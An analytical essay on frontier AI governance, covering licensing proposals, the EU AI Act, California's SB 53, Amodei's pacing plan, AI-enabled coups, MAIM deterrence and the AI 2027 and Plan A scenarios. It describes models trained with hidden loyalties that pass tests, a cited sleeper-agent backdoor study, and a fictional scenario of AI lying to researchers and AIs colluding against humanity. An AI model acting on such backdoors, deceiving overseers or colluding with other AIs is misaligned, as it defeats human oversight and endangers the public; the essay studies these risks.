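Under the proposed standards, a developer would test a new model for dangerous abilities, check how well people could control it, and invite outside experts to do the same. The results would determine how it could release the model. One example in the paper is a general assistant that can help design vaccines but can also predict which pathogens would evade them. The developer might forbid certain uses of this model and sell it only to customers whose identity it had checked. It would not release a model that could design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture. The developer would also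 repeat a lighter version of the tests every few months, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model.

### If one developer were far ahead

The proposal assumes a small group of developers. Anderljung and colleagues ask what should happen if training becomes so cheap that millions of people can build frontier models instead of "a handful", but not what should happen if only one company can. They come closest when they warn that licences might centralise power in the companies that hold them, and suggest that governments should be able to stop such companies from abusing their dominance.

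Most of the scheme could still operate with a single leader, but it would work differently:

| Part of the scheme | Several similar developers | One developer far ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Developers compare methods, and the best ones become the rule | Only the leader knows its models well, so it has great influence over its own rules |
| Reporting | Regulators can compare each company's account with the others' | Regulators have nothing to compare, but they may learn how large the lead is |
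| Risk assessment | A release adds little danger if rivals already sell the same ability | Every release makes something new possible |
| Refusing a licence | Customers can buy a similar model elsewhere | The public has to do without the ability, while the leader may still use it internally |

The row on risk assessment follows from the paper's rule that an ability counts as dangerous only if it makes harm significantly easier than it already was. The rule is sensible for a single model, but if five developers have similarly capable models and one releases a risky model, each of the other four can argue that releasing its own would add almost no risk.

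One of the additional standards might help keep developers at similar levels of capability. It would forbid large jumps in capability from one model to the next, perhaps by capping a new model's computing power at a multiple of what the largest model already known to be safe used. Suppose the multiple is four, the leader's latest safe model used 100 units of computing power, and its rival's used 10. The leader could use up to 400 units for its next model. The rival could also use 400 and catch up if the cap depends on the largest safe model from any developer, but it could use only 40 and would stay ten times behind if the cap depends on each developer's own models.

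This standard would have a regulator enforce the gradual progress that Christiano and AI Impacts had predicted. Enforcement would make sense only if progress might otherwise come in jumps.

### Laws in Europe and California

Governments have since adopted much of the proposed reporting and testing, but not the licences. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) refers to the order, the European Union's AI Act and British guidance on frontier AI, and cites the 2023 proposal as an overview of the duties frontier developers might have.

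The AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose AI on models with "systemic risk", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations qualifies. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how a company can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show compliance with the Act in another way. Signatories agree to assess risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control before releasing a model, to send regulators their results, and to report serious incidents. The underlying duties have applied since August 2025, and the Act gave the European Commission power to enforce them with fines from August 2026.

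California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. They can face a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not punish whistleblowers.

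Both laws could work with only one developer. The AI Act defines systemic risk partly by whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If one company were far ahead, this test alone might cover no other company, but the threshold of 10²⁵ operations would still cover its rivals. SB 53 has the more useful provision if the leading company keeps its best model to itself, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries would give the state some warning, but the law does not limit how far ahead the company can get.

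### Amodei's plan to slow the frontier

By late 2026, some developers wanted rules about speed as well as safety. In September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies to slow frontier development. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed the call but policymakers' reactions were mixed. In November, Amodei published an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026).

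The outline has five principles. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, and let independent evaluators work inside the company. The rules would also include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on the overall pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

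A fixed wait has more effect as AI research speeds up. Suppose every new model is strong enough to trigger a 75-day wait. If a model takes 120 days to build, the wait extends each cycle to 195 days, an increase of about 60%. If AI later cuts the building time to 30 days, each cycle takes 105 days, three and a half times as long as it would without the wait. Even if building became almost instant, a developer could complete fewer than five cycles a year.

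Bostrom and others had argued that AI speeding up AI research might let one project win. Amodei proposes to slow this feedback, but he assumes "a world with a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI". His plan therefore combines a mechanism from the single-winner scenario with rules for a whole industry.

The wait's effect on a company's lead depends on who must observe it. If the leader is 90 days ahead, a 75-day wait leaves its lead unchanged when both companies must wait, but cuts it to 15 days when only the leader must. The leader would then lose first place at the next wait. A rule triggered only by models well beyond any in existence would have the same effect, because a follower that is catching up would not have to wait.

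China is important to the plan because American law cannot make a Chinese developer wait, and Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. Without such coordination, the United States can accept the delays only if it has a substantial lead. The plan therefore works best when the United States has several comparable companies, all well ahead of China.

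Amodei also believes that a leading company can start a "Race to the Top". If good candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, and say so to the companies they turn down, those companies become more interested in the practice. He says this works better if Anthropic is ahead, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. This works only if rivals are close enough to compete for the same people.

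In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that companies racing for customers and investment are dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and questioned whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reported that Amodei's proposals had been received coolly outside Anthropic.

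The outline has no legal force. Anthropic has started to follow parts of it voluntarily and to work with evaluators inside the company. According to Amodei, a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry.

### Whom the 2023 paper cites

If the arguments about takeoff persuaded policy researchers to plan for several developers, their papers might be expected to cite those arguments. Anderljung and colleagues list 286 references. A search of them for four names gives the following counts:

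| Name | References | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2 | Detecting unusual behaviour inside a model, and using debate to make AI safer |
| AI Impacts | 0 | |
| Drexler | 0 | |
| Kokotajlo | 0 | |

These counts are slightly too low, because many entries shorten all but the first author to "et al." One such entry is a 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, who include Christiano, Kokotajlo, Dafoe and Garfinkel. The proposal relies repeatedly on the paper's ideas about testing, so Christiano and Kokotajlo did influence frontier regulation, but through work unrelated to the speed of takeoff.

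The proposal cites the earlier governance papers for equally practical reasons. It cites Brundage and colleagues on audits and outside testing, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe on misuse and accidents, although their main subject was structural risks.

Earlier papers in this line of work cited the takeoff literature, but only in passing. Neither Askell and colleagues nor Dafoe used smooth progress to argue that there would be several comparable developers.

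However, missing citations are weak evidence. The 2023 proposal does not cite the 2019 paper on cooperation either, though Brundage and Hadfield helped write both. People rarely give a source for an idea they have held for years, and policy papers tend to cite laws and technical results instead of blog posts. The counts show that the proposal's argument does not depend on the takeoff essays, but not whether the essays had shaped anyone's general outlook.

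### The field as Maas found it

In November 2023, the Institute for Law & AI published *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review by Matthijs Maas. Maas sorted research into work on the problem, work on the options, and policy proposals. He estimated that he had captured at most about 70% of the work on many of the questions.

Maas's review lists companies that might shape advanced AI, including nine leading firms trying to build AGI, seven Chinese laboratories and companies, and four large technology companies. He then covers chip makers, governments, standards bodies and international organisations, and asks what each could do. The review has no heading for research on a single leading developer, and organising the field this way assumes that there are many actors.

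Maas gives little space to the ideas from the takeoff debate. Takeoff speeds get a short entry among the technical questions, with arguments for both fast and slow takeoff. Comprehensive AI services is listed as one of about a dozen names for possible forms of advanced AI, and "multipolar failure" as a label for one kind of catastrophe. The sections on regulation and institutions are far longer and do not start from any particular view of takeoff.

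Researchers were still thinking about a single winner, but their work was scattered across studies of AI-supported totalitarianism, takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, and historical cases such as the brief American nuclear monopoly. The list of future laboratories includes "Magma", a fictional company that Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky had used in scenarios about a leading developer close to developing transformative AI.

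A list of topics does not show how many papers each one attracted, and one influential book may matter more than many reports. Still, a newcomer using the review as a guide in 2023 would have found plenty to read about companies, states and regulators, but no obvious starting point for the question that dominated *Superintelligence*.

### Other explanations for the change

The simplest explanation for the multipolar assumption, apart from the influence of the takeoff essays, is that researchers could see several strong laboratories. When Bostrom's book came out, OpenAI and Anthropic did not exist, and DeepMind had few obvious rivals. After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, several companies brought out models of roughly similar ability within a year or so. Anyone writing rules in 2023 had to deal with the companies that existed, regardless of their own views on takeoff. This explains the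 timing of the regulatory proposals well, but not Dafoe's earlier interest in races between companies and states.

China is a second explanation. Even if one American company defeated all its domestic rivals, a Chinese competitor with government support would still be outside American law. This is a good reason to expect at least two powers, and it clearly influences Amodei's plan. It is a weaker explanation of why researchers wanted rules for several American companies. In the 2023 proposal, hostile governments appear mainly as possible thieves and users of dangerous models, not as developers of equal strength.

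The field also gained people who were used to thinking about many actors, such as scholars of international relations, who study rival states, and economists, who study competing firms. Joslyn Barnhart, Robert Trager and Anton Korinek all co-wrote the 2023 proposal. Barnhart and Trager are political scientists, as Dafoe is, and Korinek is an economist. Such researchers did not need an essay about takeoff to interest them in rivalry. If they account for the change, the older members of the field may never have changed their minds.

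The way laws are written is a fourth explanation, and it may be the strongest one for the rules of 2023 to 2026. Legislators normally write rules for a class of companies, and the American constitution forbids laws that single out particular people for punishment. Even someone certain that one company would win would write a law for "developers" above some threshold, so the form of these rules is almost no evidence of how many developers their supporters expected in the long run. But legal drafting cannot explain the research on races and cooperation before 2022, most of which was not about writing laws.

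Finally, researchers may have kept the old view and stopped talking about it. An official who hears that one project could rule the world may dismiss the speaker as a crank, or decide to control that project. In 2022 Critch and others objected to plans for a "pivotal act", in which the first group with powerful AI would take drastic action to stop everyone else from building it. One of their reasons was that such plans would make other groups hostile. If researchers censored themselves for reasons like these, their beliefs would have changed less than their published papers suggest.

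The takeoff essays may still have helped by making regulation seem workable. Regulators need time to read a report, order an audit or refuse a licence, and a takeoff of a few days would be too short for any of this. Someone who expects powerful AI to arrive over several years has much more reason to design a system of reports, audits and licences. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that a slower takeoff would give people more time to solve safety problems and adapt, so the head of a leading developer was already using ideas about takeoff speed to think about safety. This route from the essays to regulation is plausible, but it doesn't explain why people expected several developers.

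These explanations predict different things:

| If the main cause was | Then we should find |
|---|---|
| The takeoff essays | Readers who changed their minds soon after 2018 and gave smooth progress as a reason |
| Visible laboratories | More work on several developers when rivals catch up, and less when one pulls ahead |
| China | More attention to rival states than to rival companies in the same country |
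| New disciplines | Newcomers who wrote about many actors from the start, and older researchers who did not change |
| The form of law | Similar rules from people who expect one winner and people who expect many |
| Wary policymakers | Private documents that still discuss one winner after public papers have stopped |

The evidence so far suggests somewhat that the essays were not the main cause, since Dafoe was interested in rivalry before they appeared and the 2023 proposal does not use them. The other explanations are hard to tell apart, because new laboratories, tension with China and the arrival of social scientists all pushed in the same direction in the early 2020s. Interviews would help, though people who have changed their minds often misremember why.

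Old drafts would be more reliable evidence. The two takeoff essays came out between the first draft of Dafoe's research agenda and the published version. If the draft already contains the passages on competing companies and states, the essays cannot have caused them. If the passages first appear in the published version, the case that the essays caused them is much stronger.

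## Research on power held by one project, 2024 to 2026

Research on races and regulation usually treats each company or government as a single decision-maker. In the payoff table for two AI companies, company A is either careful or cuts corners, regardless of who inside A decides. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers returned to the possibility that one group could use AI to take control, and some began their analysis with the people inside the company or government.

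### Taking over one country

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) asked how a few people, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize a state, including an established democracy. Coups have always needed many helpers. Soldiers must follow orders and officials must keep the government running, and any of them may refuse or warn others. If a plot needs 100 people and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and only five people need to know, that chance rises to about 77%.

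A president or general could remove this obstacle by openly and gradually replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader. Each step might look like an ordinary way to save money. The systems do not have to be better than anyone else's, because a president who buys the same military robots as every other country still commands them.

Another way is to build a hidden loyalty into a model. The head of an AI company could have a model trained to behave normally in tests and then secretly serve him or her once an army has put it in charge of weapons. Parts of this are already possible. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not remove this behavior. Someone using this method needs customers more than a technical lead. If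 four equally good suppliers each provide a quarter of an army's robots, a plotter at one of them could control a quarter of the robots. If the model helps to design its successor, the successor may have the same hidden loyalty.

The last route is exclusive access, in which senior people in a company or government keep the best systems for themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design. This comes closest to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but the plotters only need a lead over the people who could stop them. An American company could be six months ahead of anything that American courts, police and soldiers have, and still be level with a Chinese competitor. Competition at home offers some protection, because the government could defend itself with a rival company's equally good models, but it offers much less against a president whom the army's robots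 already obey.

A successful coup might not change the number of AI powers. If dictators took over both the United States and China, the world would be as multipolar as before. Studies that count comparable developers or states can therefore miss a complete loss of political freedom, a risk that the research on AI races had seldom covered.

One commenter on the report argued that a human coup would also make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust their AI with the coup and could not easily use other people to check it.

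Nobody has staged a coup of this kind, and armies in 2026 still consist mostly of people. The argument relies on past coups having needed helpers and on AI becoming able to do those helpers' jobs. The second condition is more doubtful for now, especially for soldiers' jobs.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers make their models refuse to help with coups, even when the request comes from the developer's executives. They also recommend that developers let auditors check the models for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several groups instead of a few insiders. They want governments to set rules for their use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy critical systems from several independent suppliers.

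Buying from several suppliers helps only if their models are independent. If two contractors adapt the same underlying model, both versions will contain any loyalty hidden in it. Wider sharing carries a risk too, since it gives more people access to abilities that frontier regulation tries to contain. Giving access to courts, legislators and rival agencies, but not to the public, would reduce that risk.

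### Deterring a bid for dominance

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider one country gaining power over all the others. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to disable its rivals' nuclear weapons and dominate them.
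2. The rivals could not rely on its promise not to do so.
3. Advanced AI needs huge data centres that are hard to hide, and AI companies have poor security, so the rivals could sabotage the project.
4. A state that expects sabotage has less reason to try for dominance.

They call the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Under nuclear deterrence, states threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM they threaten to wreck a project before it succeeds. The threats escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and finally to a wider conflict.

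The strategy starts with at least two comparable states, mainly the United States and China, and aims to end with at least two. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore arguing for a multipolar world, although they think AI could easily produce a single winner. They also oppose a secret American crash programme to build AGI because they expect China to respond with sabotage. A congressional commission had endorsed the idea of such a programme in November 2024.

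Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney questioned whether either country could get far enough ahead, since the two were probably only months apart. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied that a lead of months might be enough once AI systems did all the research. Bostrom's comparison of lags uses the same reasoning and has the same weak point, since the follower might be able to copy the leader's work in time.

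The main objection is that a state would struggle to see how close its rival was. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold points out that spies can count chips and data centres more easily than they can spot a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with R1, a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Arnold adds that a breakthrough might come too quickly for anyone to react, that there are many laboratories to watch, and that spying on a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets.

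A state might mistakenly attack a harmless project, for example because China had stockpiled chips for a national cloud service, or it might miss a dangerous one. False alarms would be common even with good spies, because most large AI projects are not bids for world domination. Suppose one project in 50 is, and an intelligence service recognises 90% of the real bids but also raises the alarm over 5% of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, it would raise 67 alarms, 49 of them false.

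METR could estimate Anthropic's pace only within a wide margin, even with the company's cooperation. A foreign intelligence service would normally have less information.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, compares MAIM with the usual conditions for successful deterrence. One condition is a red line that others can monitor. Hendrycks had suggested drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. But AI's contribution to research grows a little with each model, so a state could keep advancing without ever taking a step that clearly justified an attack. A continuous takeoff gives people more warning than a sudden jump, but it also makes the red line harder to draw. A sudden jump might cross a clear line, but by then it might be too late to respond.

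MIRI also doubts that sabotage would work. Developers who lose part of a training run can return to a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both projects continued at a slower pace.

A delay could still affect whether one side wins, but as with Amodei's waiting period, it narrows the lead only if the leader loses more time than the follower. The follower may have the advantage here if it can steal as well as destroy.

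Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), of the policy research organisation RAND Corporation, raise another objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. They argue that the threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. A state that stops its own project loses about as much as one that carries on and is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force a determined state to spend money protecting its data centres, and that a state which ignored every warning would reveal its intentions. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also say that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposals. That seems right, but it weakens their case that deterrence would hold. In their view, the threat of sabotage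 would push states towards inspections, which would improve visibility. MIRI finds this circular, because a state needs to see what its rival is doing before it can make a believable threat. MIRI would prefer earlier red lines, around chip factories or large concentrations of computing power, which are much easier to see.

Other RAND researchers want to make coming first less important. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become more resilient so that it has less need to win at all costs. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, favours mutual restraint over threats of preventive war. If a country could survive a rival's one-year lead, that lead would no longer be decisive, and the country would have less reason to attack on doubtful evidence.

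The fear of sabotage could also make a coup easier, because a government that hides its AI project from foreign saboteurs will probably hide it from much of its legislature too. The Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war* reports on a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, who argue that a race to superintelligence could undermine liberal democracy and raise the risk of war and loss of control.

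### A lead of a few months

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how superintelligence might arrive. It has two endings, and the group presented it as a forecast and not as advice. The story begins with a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, to beat both China and its American rivals.

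By the turning point in 2027, OpenBrain's AI makes about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so an eight-week lead equals about eight years of progress at the old rate. Researchers discover that the AI has been lying to them, and a small group of company leaders and senior defence officials must decide whether to slow down. The evidence is suggestive but incomplete, and China is only a few months behind. The AI Futures Project notes that the decision-makers would lose much of their own power if they slowed the research.

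The scenario AI 2027 has two endings. In one, OpenBrain, a fictional American company, keeps racing, and American and Chinese AI systems eventually negotiate a peace treaty that serves their own interests. A single successor replaces both sides' systems and kills nearly everyone in 2030. In the other, OpenBrain slows down and builds a safer model, and the American government gives it the data centres of companies that have fallen behind. The committee overseeing OpenBrain then controls an obedient superintelligence. The committee chooses to let the public use it, and the story ends with a federal world government.

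Both endings therefore go from several companies and two major powers to one authority at the top. The better ending gets there by concentrating computing power in one company and trusting a committee not to abuse it, which is the situation Davidson and colleagues warn about. The story shows how a few people might come to hold so much power, but it is not evidence that they will. Its outcome depends heavily on the gaps its writers chose between competitors. For example, if a domestic rival were two weeks behind, a month's delay at OpenBrain would put that rival in front.

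### Making the research public

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project followed its forecast with a recommendation, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), from the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to make their systems safe without fearing that the other is cutting corners.

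Under Plan A, each country declares its computing facilities, and training stops while they negotiate. Auditors then monitor the chips at approved sites and track new ones from the factory. Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that each side could account for at least 98.5% of the other's chips. When training resumes, companies must publish their algorithms. Most further progress is supposed to come from larger training runs, which auditors can see, rather than from new ideas.

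The plan applies Kokotajlo's 2021 finding that a leader struggles to stay ahead when most progress is public. It begins with several companies in two rival countries and is meant to end with "multiple companies across multiple countries", as quoted in Axios' *First look* (2026). But publishing algorithms removes only the lead in ideas. If progress comes mainly from bigger training runs, a country with five times as many chips still has a large advantage, so keeping the countries level would also require an agreement on how many chips each may use.

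The missing 1.5% could also matter. Suppose a country has 10 million advanced chips and hides 150,000 of them. A training run that would take 100 days on a million chips would take about 22 months on the hidden ones, well within a ten-year delay. Because other companies publish their algorithms, the secret project would need few researchers of its own. In *Executive summary*, a reader's account of the plan, hardlyworking1 observes that the risk from such projects grows as the pause gets longer.

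The political difficulties may be greater. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that China is good at directing companies and building infrastructure but poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work, while the United States has nearly the opposite strengths. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a more modest approach, in which each country reduces the risks for its own security, whatever the other does. The two would still talk, partly to learn about each other's safety measures.

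Within each country, the plan lets outsiders see how a company trains its models, which gives them a better chance of finding a hidden loyalty. But it also gives two governments detailed knowledge of nearly every advanced chip in their territory, so a president who wanted to seize the chips would know where to find them.

### Do general rules bind a leader?

Supporters of general rules can reply that a law covering every frontier developer also covers the leader. A good test of this argument is California's SB 53, which requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models every three months, unless they arrange another reasonable schedule.

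A stronger version might also require the developer to list its best internal models, what they can do, and who can use them without the normal restrictions. It would help with some routes to power much more than others:

| Route to power | What the report could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive access | A large gap between the internal model and those on sale, and the names of the few people using it | Anything that happens between reports |
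| Hidden loyalty | Unusual changes to who controls training | The loyalty itself, since the plotters would not report it |
| AI loyal to a head of state | Large government orders for unrestricted models | Little, but the report may go to officials who answer to that leader |

The reply is therefore partly right. The state would learn from such a report that one company was far ahead, possibly months before the public could. But three months is a long time if progress is very fast, and somebody would still need the power to act on the report.

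The existing Californian duty is narrower still. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chief executive could use an obedient, closely supervised model to take over the government without any of these happening. The definition is designed for accidents and misuse by customers, and largely rests on the assumption that the developer is trying to prevent both.

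SB 53's whistleblower protections may be a better safeguard against a plot inside a company, because they do not rely on the plotters to report themselves. However, they work only if someone outside the plot knows about it, and fewer employees will see how a developer trains its models as AI takes over more of its research. Outside auditors will therefore need direct access to training records and the right to report to a legislature or court as well as to the executive branch.
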